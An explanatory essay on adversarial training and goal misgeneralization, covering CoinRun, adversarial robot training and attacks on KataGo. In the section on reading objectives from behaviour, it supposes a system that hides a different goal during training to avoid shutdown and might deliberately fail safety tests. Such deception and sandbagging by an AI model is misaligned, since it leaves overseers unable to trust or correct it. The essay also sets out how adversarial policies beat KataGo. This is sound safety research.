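# Does training against a learned adversary make an AI's objectives robust, or only its skills?

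## What it means for a skill or an objective to be robust

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning system more reliable by finding situations in which it fails as it learns a task, and training it on those failures. The search can be done by a person, a fixed procedure, or a second AI system that is rewarded when the first does badly. This second system is called a learned adversary, and the first is the trained agent. Researchers have used learned adversaries against simulated robots, Go programs and language models. People who work on AI safety want to know whether this training changes what a system aims at, or only how well it pursues the aim it already had.

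An experiment with no adversary shows the difference most clearly. CoinRun is a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) altered the game so that the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Once the agent had become good at these, the researchers put the coin in random places. The agent usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level, handling the enemies and obstacles as competently as before.

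The 10 points are the agent's reward, the number that training tries to increase. Training produces a policy, a rule that takes in the picture on the screen and returns an action. Once training ends, the reward no longer affects the policy. Moving the coin was a distribution shift, meaning that the agent now met situations of a kind that its training had not included. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had required the same moves in every training level, so an agent pursuing either goal would have earned the full reward.

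"Go right" is a proxy goal here, meaning an unintended goal that requires nearly the same behaviour as the intended one during training but different behaviour elsewhere. A level with the coin in the middle is a distinguishing level, because an agent that pursues the proxy there does badly on the intended goal. The CoinRun agent had skill robustness because it stayed competent when conditions changed, but it lacked objective robustness because it did not go for the coin when the two goals required different behaviour. Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit of a proxy goal in new situations after training with correct rewards.

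Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with the coin made invisible. The agent's score hardly changed, so it had probably been hitting coins by accident on its way to the end. But in a similar comparison by Langosco and colleagues, the agent missed the coin less often than an agent blind to coins would have, so it may have kept a weak tendency to seek coins.

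### Why training can leave the goal open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the ambiguity precisely in a lemma. Suppose an intended objective U and a rival Ũ have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation, but in some situation outside training, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. An agent that pursues Ũ competently everywhere is then also optimal for U in training. A training procedure that may return any competent agent with an optimal score may therefore return this one, which fails by U in the new situation.

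That proof's result depends mostly on its assumptions, and the proof gives no probabilities. The goal an agent learns depends on what its network and learning algorithm pick up easily, which is hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that their own maze agents followed shape more than colour.

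The ambiguity doesn't have to be perfect, either. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent in a small grid world collected apples for reward and could pick up shields to protect itself from monsters. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present. In episodes of 200 steps, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. Its training had contained evidence that apples gave reward and shields didn't, but valuing shields too much had reduced its reward very little.

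### Reading an objective off behaviour

When researchers in this area say that the CoinRun agent "wants" to go right, they are mostly describing its behaviour rather than its internals. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing that task well, and they call a model capable of a task if a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Goal misgeneralization then requires that the model could carry out the intended goal in the new setting, but that its behaviour fits some other goal instead. The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

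Langosco and colleagues put a version of this into probabilities. They compare two explanations of a path through an environment. On the "agent" explanation, the path comes from something pursuing one of a list of possible rewards R:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | R) × P(R)

On the "device" explanation it comes from some fixed rule d that maps observations to actions with no goal behind it:

P(path | device) = Σ P(path | d) × P(d)

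A failure counts as goal misgeneralization when reward is low and "agent" is the more probable explanation of the behaviour. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, with paths built to show each kind of failure, paths that headed straight for the goal's old location were classed as an agent's with probability 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, the probability was 0.07. The calculation needs a full list of candidate goals and quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers rely on experiments for real games.

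In one such experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the CoinRun agent was heading right or heading for the wall. The agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates to standing at the wall, so anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

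Some philosophers doubt that any of this measures a fact about the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that one can always describe a goal in more or less detail, and that a measure of goal-directedness captures only how well a formal model fits what it models. That seems right, but to answer the question about adversarial training, we only need to know which of two stated goals better fits the behaviour in levels where they conflict.

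There is also evidence that such attributions predict behaviour. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, some on one object and some on two in succession, then offered them pairs of objects in 276 test environments. They fitted a single score per object on three quarters of the pairs. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Agents trained on a second object still valued features of the first, which suggests that adversarial training added late may not replace what a system learned before.

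An agent's behaviour can also reflect a mixture of influences. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model navigate grids to reach a goal square. Given two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It was still heading for the goal square, but it was also drawn to keys.

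A behavioural definition leaves out motive. Shah and colleagues imagine two very capable systems. One does the task as its designers intended. The other has a different goal but knows that its designers may shut it down if it misbehaves, so it also does the task and behaves identically in training. A reward-seeking system, which chooses actions by what it believes its grader rewards, would be just as hard to spot as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Arghal and colleagues add that such a system might even fail a safety test on purpose if that served it. A behavioural test can expose a hidden motive only if it includes a situation where that motive changes what the system does.

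### Benign and malign failures

The worry that goals in particular might need adversarial training goes back to 2018, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano divided the failures of AI systems into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system encounters something new that it can't handle, and it behaves erratically or lets an outside attacker exploit it. In a malign failure, it remains competent but pursues an unintended goal. Christiano did not think it necessary, or possible, to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He was more hopeful about malign failures, and one of his proposals was to train an adversary to search for them. The main obstacle, he said, is that if the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, the search will always miss some failures that later turn up in the real world.

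Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, split robustness into two axes, capabilities and alignment, and concluded that more robustness is not always good, because one might prefer a system with the wrong objective to become confused in new situations. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, defined each axis. An agent is capability robust if it performs well on its own behavioural objective away from its training conditions. It is objective robust if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would be aligned with the objective it was trained on.

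A second agent in Shah and colleagues' paper shows how skill can make the outcome worse. It earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, a partner bot that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a partner that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties, even though it could observe its recent reward. It scored well below zero, while doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same point about general-purpose systems, whose growing capabilities could let them pursue misaligned goals more effectively.

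Some readers have questioned whether failures divide this neatly. One reader of Hubinger's post expected performance to rise smoothly with computing power, data and model size, with no clear divide between the two sorts of robustness. Another, commenting on Mikulik's post, asked why every failure isn't a failure of objective if the objective is "maximize reward". The reply was that some cases are clear in practice, such as when a robot that plans by search has the right reward written into it but fails because the search is too hard. Researchers can also test for the difference by retraining a model a little. If it quickly learns to do the task right, it was probably able to all along.

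Some failures are still hard to classify. Barnes (2021), in *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful*, describes a model that does not count a shooting as an injury. The model might lack the knowledge that bullets injure people, which would be a failure of skill. It might have that knowledge but pursue a different objective, which would be a failure of alignment. Or it might have learned that people care only about injuries from swords and knives, because nearly all the injuries in its training data were of that kind. Barnes was unsure how to classify this last case, and suggested asking whether the problem would shrink or grow as the model became more capable.

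### What an adversary can change

The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) treats an adversary as an agent whose environment includes the trained agent. Adversaries differ mainly in what they control.

Some adversaries act on a body, pushing a simulated robot or altering its actions or its physics at each step. Others play the opponent in a game, where skill alone is a poor defence. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) pointed out that even superhuman programs such as AlphaZero are highly vulnerable to attack. An adversary may instead choose the level before play begins, or settings such as friction that hold for a whole episode. Against a language model, it supplies text. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022) describes how people, helped by a software tool, searched for failures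 in a text generator that had to avoid describing injuries, a search that a learned adversary does in their place.

An adversary that controls one part of the environment may have no control over another, and this matters a great deal for objectives. If an adversary could only shove the CoinRun agent, the agent would learn to keep its footing but would still run to the right-hand wall. An adversary that could place the coin, and was rewarded for the agent's failures, should learn to put the coin off the agent's path, where an agent that just runs right would miss it.

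Making the adversary stronger doesn't always help. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that disturbances add up over an episode, so an attack that is too strong can make the task impossible and leave the agent with nothing to learn from. The agent also learns little from an attack that is too weak.

### The case for an adversary, and the evidence it needs

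Barnes's post explains most clearly why an adversary might help with objectives. A model may have learned a "stupid heuristic" that works only because of an arbitrary correlation in its training data. For example, an image classifier might rely on faint high-frequency noise. An adversary looks for examples where the heuristic and the intended pattern disagree. Training on these examples, which don't need to be disasters, removes the reason to rely on the heuristic.

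A comment under the post illustrates what this requires. Suppose the researchers' preparation of their dog pictures left a telltale artefact in each one. The adversary must be able to break up the artefact while keeping the picture recognisable as a dog. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand what the adversary may alter without changing the right answer, which is much harder for a vague goal such as "be helpful" than for a picture of a dog. The comments also raise the question of whether a different dataset, perhaps a far more expensive one, or a different loss function (the formula that scores errors in training) would work as well. If so, the benefit comes from the examples, and the adversary is just one way of getting them. Finding out requires an experiment that compares training against the adversary with these alternatives.

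Barnes also hoped, more ambitiously, that an adversary might expose a deceptive model by fooling it into thinking that its moment to defect had come. One reader objected that an adversary can't fool every model every time, and Barnes softened the wording. The objection is serious because a deceptive model can recognise a staged opportunity and choose not to defect, whereas a model that relies on an accidental correlation isn't trying to hide it.

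A rise in an agent's score after adversarial training is weak evidence about its objective. An experiment tests the objective only if it puts the agent in situations where the intended goal and the proxy goal call for different behavior. The agent must also stay competent there, since an incompetent agent's behavior does not show which goal it is pursuing, and it must not have been trained directly on those situations.

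The repairs to the CoinRun agent show how much that last condition matters. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. But those levels were of the same kind as the test levels, so the agent had already practised the tested behaviour. Shah and colleagues scattered the coin over only the rightmost fifth of each training level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in levels it had never seen. This is better evidence of a changed objective, because the agent had never encountered a coin in the left four-fifths of a level during training, although the coin and the game were still the same. In both experiments the researchers already knew which correlation to break, whereas a learned adversary would have to find it from reward alone.

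## Simulated robots trained against a disturbing adversary

Researchers usually train a robot's controller in a simulator because practice on a real robot is slow, expensive and dangerous. But the simulator's physics is never quite right, so a controller that walks well in simulation may fall over on a real floor. To address this, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed training the controller against a learned adversary in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL). Most later work on adversaries for simulated robots starts from their method.

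Pinto and colleagues took their main idea from control theory, which is that an error in the simulated physics acts on the robot like an extra force. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect is as if something were pushing back on the robot's foot where it touches the floor. They thought it infeasible to list everything the simulation might get wrong, such as mass or friction, in order to train on many combinations. Instead, they reasoned that a robot that can withstand any push should also withstand errors that act like pushes. There are too many possible sequences of pushes to try them all, so they trained a second system to find the harmful ones.

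### The game and the training loop

At each time step, the agent and the adversary both observe the positions and speeds of the robot's parts. The agent sets the torques at the joints, and the adversary applies forces at points the researchers chose, such as the feet. The simulator then computes the resulting motion and gives the agent a reward r and the adversary −r, which makes the game zero-sum.

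Write μ for the agent's policy, ν for the adversary's, and s, a and b for the state, the agent's action and the adversary's force. The agent's problem is then:

max over μ of min over ν of E[ Σ r(s, a, b) ]

The sum runs over the time steps of an episode, and E is the average over random outcomes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward against the adversary that reduces that reward the most, so this is a form of minimax training.

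Nobody can solve this exactly for a walking robot, so Pinto and colleagues trained the agent and the adversary in turns. Both policies started random. The agent trained for a while against a frozen adversary, then the adversary trained against the frozen agent, and the cycle repeated. The adversary has to keep learning because the agent could otherwise adapt to its particular pattern of disturbances.

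The researchers must also set a limit on how hard the adversary may push. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. As the limit rises, the agent spends more of its training on its worst episodes. Too high a limit makes learning unstable and can make the task impossible.

### The 2017 results

Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator: a pole balanced on a cart (InvertedPendulum), a flat two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a three-link swimmer (Swimmer), a one-legged hopper (Hopper) and a two-legged walker (Walker2d). They trained 50 policies per task from different random starting points. The baseline was TRPO, the learning algorithm that RARL uses, without an adversary.

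Without any disturbance, RARL's average reward was higher than the baseline's on every task except the pendulum, which both methods mastered. The gap between their best single policies was smaller. RARL's best policies scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 on Walker2d, compared with 5,093 and 5,418 for the baseline's, but scored slightly less than the baseline's best on Swimmer and Hopper. RARL's higher average on those last two tasks probably came from having fewer bad training runs.

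The researchers next froze the finished agents and trained a new adversary against them. The RARL agents did better than the baseline agents, as expected, since they had practised against similar adversaries. The tests with altered physics are more informative, because the agents had trained with only one torso mass and one level of friction. The baseline's reward fell sharply as friction moved away from its training value, while RARL's fell less. RARL also did better on most combinations of changed mass and friction. Its adversary had only pushed on the body, so what the agent learned from being pushed also helped it under physics it had not trained on.

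That is good evidence that the agent's skills are robust, but it doesn't show whether its objective is. HalfCheetah is rewarded for running forward, even when its torso is heavier or the floor is more slippery. An agent that had instead learned to head for the right-hand side of the simulated world would have made the same movements in every test. The later robot studies have the same limitation, because they keep one reward throughout and include no level where the intended objective and a mistaken one would lead to different behavior.

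### One adversary or several

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, found that training against a single adversary doesn't reliably make even an agent's skills robust. They illustrate why with a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on a north wind, the robot learns to walk straight by pushing north at every step. When the wind stops, it keeps pushing north and may lose its balance.

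A made-up example shows the problem. Let the wind w be +1 from the north and −1 from the south, let c be the robot's counter-force, and let its loss of balance be (w − c)². Against a steady north wind, the robot does best with c = 1, for a loss of 0. With the same counter-force, its loss is 1 when there is no wind and 4 when the wind comes from the south. With c = 0, its loss is 1 in either wind, and no other counter-force has a lower worst-case loss. But training against a north wind won't keep c at 0, because leaning into that wind reduces the loss. Once the robot leans north, the adversary gains by switching to a south wind, the robot adapts, and the cycle can repeat forever.

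This game has no stable pair of pure strategies, which are fixed ways of playing. It does have a stable solution if the adversary uses a mixed strategy, which picks at random among pure ones. Before each walk, the adversary tosses a coin to choose a side, then blows from that side throughout. The robot's expected loss is then ½(1 − c)² + ½(1 + c)² = 1 + c², which is lowest at c = 0.

The usual adversary network can't play that mixed strategy, because it draws new random noise at every time step. If the noise is small, the robot can still learn to counter the average wind. If it is large, gusts from the two sides cancel out over a walk. In both cases, the robot doesn't learn to handle a strong, persistent wind that might come from either side.

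Vinitsky and colleagues therefore trained a population of adversaries from different random starting points, an idea they took from game-playing programs, and drew one at random for each episode. If the robot learns to brace against one adversary's push, another can exploit this by pushing from the other side. They tested this method on Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant (a four-legged body), with adversaries that could add a disturbance of up to a quarter of the robot's maximum action.

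One test paired agents trained against a single adversary with adversaries from other training runs. Each agent scored well against its own adversary but very badly against the others, although they obeyed the same force limit. The reward at the end of training would not have revealed this weakness, because it measured only how the agent did against its own adversary. This is an example of adversary collapse, where an adversary settles on a few kinds of attack and the agent learns to resist only those.

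Agents trained against three adversaries still scored well against adversaries taken from other training runs. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that these agents' adversaries may just have been weaker. An adversary from another run also hasn't trained against the agent it now faces, so it is an easier opponent than one newly trained against that agent.

They also tested the agents without any adversary, in eight settings where different parts of the body had different friction. These are the average rewards over ten training runs:

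| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The population of adversaries helped a lot on Hopper and somewhat on Half-Cheetah. On Ant it made almost no difference, and five adversaries did no better than one. In other tests, which changed the torso's mass and the whole body's friction, a Hopper trained against one adversary did slightly worse than one trained without any (1,094 versus 1,182). Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that Pinto and colleagues got better results from a single adversary because they chose by hand where it could push.

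Domain randomization, in the last row, means training without an adversary on levels drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Here each episode had a random torso mass and friction level. This comparison helps show whether the learned adversary is needed, and on Hopper and Ant it wasn't, though domain randomization had an advantage because the tests also varied friction. On Half-Cheetah, domain randomization did worse than ordinary training. The agent had learned to run well at low friction and poorly elsewhere. When the researchers shifted the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. With an adversary, researchers don't have to choose that range, but they still have to decide what the adversary may push and how hard.

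It isn't clear why a population of adversaries helps. It may approximate a mixed strategy, or it may just raise the chance that at least one adversary is strong. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest giving a single adversary a source of randomness, so that it could mix strategies by itself, and seeing whether the population's advantage disappears. On Hopper, robustness peaked at about three adversaries, possibly because each one gets less practice when more share the same amount of training.

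### Why the training is unstable

The wind example illustrates a wider problem. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *UACER* that every update to the adversary changes both the states the agent meets and the rewards it gets, so the agent has to adapt to a new opponent before it has finished learning to handle the old one.

One might blame this on large networks or noisy data, but Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), found instability without either. They studied linear quadratic systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the two players' actions, and costs depend on squares. One of their examples has a single number x for the state:

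next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w

Here u is the agent's action and w the adversary's, and both respond in proportion to x, with u = −Kx and w = −Lx. Substituting these gives:

next x = (2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L) × x

The system settles down only if the bracket lies between −1 and 1. The game has a sensible solution at about K = −5.5 and L = 0.88, where the bracket is 0.36. If training starts at K = −4.6 with no adversary, the bracket is 0.63, so the agent looks stable. But when Zhang and colleagues froze this agent and let the adversary improve, L kept rising, because the adversary has no best policy against it. Once L passes about 2.47, the bracket exceeds 1 and any disturbance grows without end. The cost is then no longer well defined, so learning can't continue.

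A better starting point doesn't guarantee success. From K = −6.6 the adversary did settle, at L = −2.56, and the system stayed stable. But when the researchers froze that adversary and trained the agent for long enough, this time the agent destabilized the system. The cost in this game is x² + u² − 2.07w², so larger disturbances w from the adversary lower the agent's cost. Against a frozen adversary, w grows along with x, so the agent can lower its cost without limit by letting x swing more and more widely.

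Zhang and colleagues proved that for linear quadratic systems, the training converges if the agent starts from a policy that can already withstand the worst disturbance and takes only one small step each time the adversary has found its best response. They also gave a way to find such a starting policy. The proof does not apply to walking robots, which are not linear quadratic systems.

### Adversaries that are too strong

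In *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022), Huang, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated car to merge onto a highway while an adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 rounds of training in the zero-sum version, the adversary had learned to block the lane completely. The agent could then only drive into the end of the ramp, and it learned nothing useful.

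Their remedy was to treat training as a leader-follower game (a Stackelberg game), in which the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then responds. This matches real use, where engineers finish a controller before it goes into service. In this game, each update to the agent accounts for how the adversary will react. In the wind example, a robot that anticipated the adversary's response would choose c = 0 straight away.

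They also changed what the adversary gets reward for:

α × (−agent's return) + (1 − α) × (best return possible in the same conditions)

A third agent, trained in the same conditions, provides an estimate of the best possible return. With α = 1, the adversary's reward is the old zero-sum one. With α = ½, the adversary maximizes the agent's regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, so it gains nothing from blocking the road for everyone. With this reward, the car learned to merge and move quickly to the far lane, and coped with a wide range of aggressiveness in the other car. In a second task, landing a spacecraft whose controls responded late, α values of 0.4 and 0.5 worked well. At 0.6 and 1 the agent became too cautious, and at 0 the agent wasn't robust.

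In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) limited the adversary's rationality. In their method, QARL, the adversary acts at random at first and gradually gets better at choosing harmful forces, provided the agent's return stays above a set floor. On 15 MuJoCo tasks, they compared QARL and other methods with SAC, a standard learning algorithm run without an adversary. Plain RARL scored 5.7% below SAC in overall performance but 10.1% above it when physical properties such as mass and friction changed. QARL scored 4.2% above SAC in overall performance and 48.7% above it when physical properties changed. Gradually raising the adversary's force limit, instead of its rationality, left the agent below SAC on both measures.

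In another experiment, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal in a maze while the adversary blew wind across part of the route. The policy trained with RARL didn't solve the task. With QARL, the robot learned to anchor one leg to the ground while it moved with the others, and it withstood winds four times as strong as those in training. The robustness test varied only the strength of the wind. Because the task has a destination, the researchers could also have tested the robot's objective by moving the goal and watching where the robot went.

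Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, describe how an overly strong adversary keeps a simulated walker low, tilted and barely moving, in states from which it can learn little. Their adversary earns −(r + R), where r is the walker's reward and R grows as the walker nears failure, for example when its torso is low. The adversary therefore loses reward while the walker is close to failure, and learns to disturb it less at those times.

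Wu and colleagues also changed how the agent estimates future reward. SAC trains two critics to estimate it and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating. An adversary's pushes make the two estimates differ more, so the lower one becomes persistently too low. To counter this, they added a penalty on the squared difference between the estimates.

Against fresh adversaries, their agents averaged 300 on a walker task and 310 on a cheetah task, compared with 258 and 268 for RARL. The evidence for an improvement is fairly weak, because each method had only five training runs and the standard deviations on these two tasks were between 27 and 52. They did not test the plain SAC agent this way, so the results don't show how much training against any of the adversaries improved on ordinary training.

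### What has replaced the original method

RARL now serves mostly as a baseline, and often a weak one. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) compares the worst scores that agents get over a range of physical settings. On one version of the Ant task, RARL averaged −1.77, compared with 1.64 for domain randomization and 4.13 for M2TD3, a newer adversarial method. RARL also came last of these three on versions of Half-Cheetah and Hopper. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) explain in *RRLS* that M2TD3 trains a critic that takes the physical settings as an input, and the adversary uses that critic to find the settings that hurt the agent most. RARL ran on an older learning algorithm than the other two methods, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with the adversary.

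An adversary can still help a little on top of other improvements. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), researchers applied constant forces to the torso of a simulated two-legged robot and timed how long it took to fall. With a simplified model of its leg linkages, the robot lasted 4.77 seconds on average. An accurate model raised the average to 8.48 seconds, and adding adversarial training raised it to 9.71, a gain about a third as large.

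Other recent work on humanoid robots achieves robust walking without a learned adversary. *Booster Gym* (2025) used basic learning methods and carefully designed variations in the training environment, and its real robot recovered its balance within a few steps after being hit by a 10 kg weight. In *ADAPT* (2026), the controller receives an explicit estimate of the outside forces acting on the robot, and copes better than the same controller without it, even under forces larger than those in training. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of treating modelling errors as extra forces. It uses neural networks to generate disturbances that depend on the robot's state, but needs no additional training, unlike an adversary, which has to learn which pushes do harm.

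Learned adversaries have also become a demanding way to test finished agents. For each method and task, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used 2,328 adversaries, trained separately against each agent, and this took about 1,382 hours of processor time.

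## Go programs trained against their attackers

The best Go programs play far better than any human, so a general lack of skill doesn't explain their losses to an adversary. It might explain why a walking robot falls over, since these robots are hard to control even without an adversary. The rules of Go are fixed, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose the game for these reasons in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. If training against an adversary can make a skill robust anywhere, it should do so in Go.

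In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

KataGo, a leading program that anyone can download, combines a neural network with a search. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are most plausible and how likely each player is to win. The search plays out promising moves, applies the network to the resulting positions, and chooses the move that looks best. Each visit adds one position to the tree of continuations, so the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches before it plays. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits are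 enough to make a recent version superhuman.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, explains how it learns in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview from March 2026. The program plays a huge number of games against itself, searching at every move. Because the network plays better with search than alone, these games show how a stronger player would move. Training adjusts the network to predict those moves and the winner, which makes the next round of searches stronger.

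KataGo trains by self-play, which resembles adversarial training because the opponent is always trying to win. Idealized forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But KataGo's only opponent in training plays the way it does, so positions that neither side steers towards rarely come up.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network to predict its replies but could not see the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions, and then to KataGo using more search.

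The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that forbade such passes, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games against the altered program.

When they trained another adversary against the altered program, it found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a large group of stones that forms a loop, around a few of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the loop and captures all of it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the stones inside the loop first, but it doesn't.

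This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. The adversary is otherwise a poor player that loses even to amateurs. In the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

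### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the patched networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu, writing as lightvector, explained that the network had improved mostly in positions shortly before the final capture, so an opponent who made the capture inevitable much earlier could probably still exploit it.

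Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence, and two defences of their own, by training new adversaries after each defence was finished. This is a harder test than the one used in robot control, which swapped in existing adversaries.

Tseng and colleagues tried two defences of their own. The first alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo on games against the latest adversary (18%) and against itself (the rest). Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most games or reached its compute limit. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board largely from small neighbourhoods. Some people suspected that this made it misjudge large loops. The replacement was a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and they trained it by self-play alone.

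None of the defences held. In the table, the last column gives the adversary's total training compute as a share of the program's.

| Defended program | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
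| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from round eight | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, continued from round eight | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
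| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The May 2024 version of KataGo resisted the attacks it had trained against but remained vulnerable to a variation on one of them. Its training had included positions from both adversaries that beat the December version. The cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's fell from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then took an older cyclic adversary and trained it for another 293 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor). It won 56% of games at 65,536 visits, with a bigger, more oblong loop. This adversary also beat earlier versions of KataGo, so they probably had the same flaw.

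After nine rounds, the program beat every adversary it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games. The adversary from the eighth round, trained further against the finished program, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, which had never played the versions from the first eight rounds, won 81% at 512 visits after using less than 5% of the program's compute. That percentage slightly understates the attack's relative compute, because most of the program's 28,296 GPU-days went into KataGo's original training. The attack took 1,401 GPU-days, about a fifth of the compute used for the nine rounds.

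The nine rounds of training cut the separate adversary's win rate to 4% when the program searched 4,096 visits. The original attack had worked against the undefended KataGo even at far higher visit counts. But the program lost 66% of its games against the undefended KataGo when both used 4,096 visits, so the training seems to have reduced its general strength somewhat.

A weak adversary can also make a defence look better than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary did badly once the program used just 16 visits of search. But the final adversary beat the programs from all three rounds, even when they searched a lot. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training.

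The vision transformer's 467% is high because the program had trained for only 563 GPU-days and the adversary's total included the 2,223 that Wang and colleagues had spent on the original attack. The adversary's additional training took about 409 GPU-days, less than the program's own. The program was also weaker than KataGo, reaching top human level only at about 32,768 visits. Still, its losses show that convolution isn't the sole cause of the weakness. Even the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

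### Why the attacks kept working

The successful cyclic attacks differ in the size and position of the loop and in the stones inside it, but an amateur who understands the trick can defend against any of them by capturing the inside stones before the adversary captures the loop. This is easy because the inside stones have few liberties.

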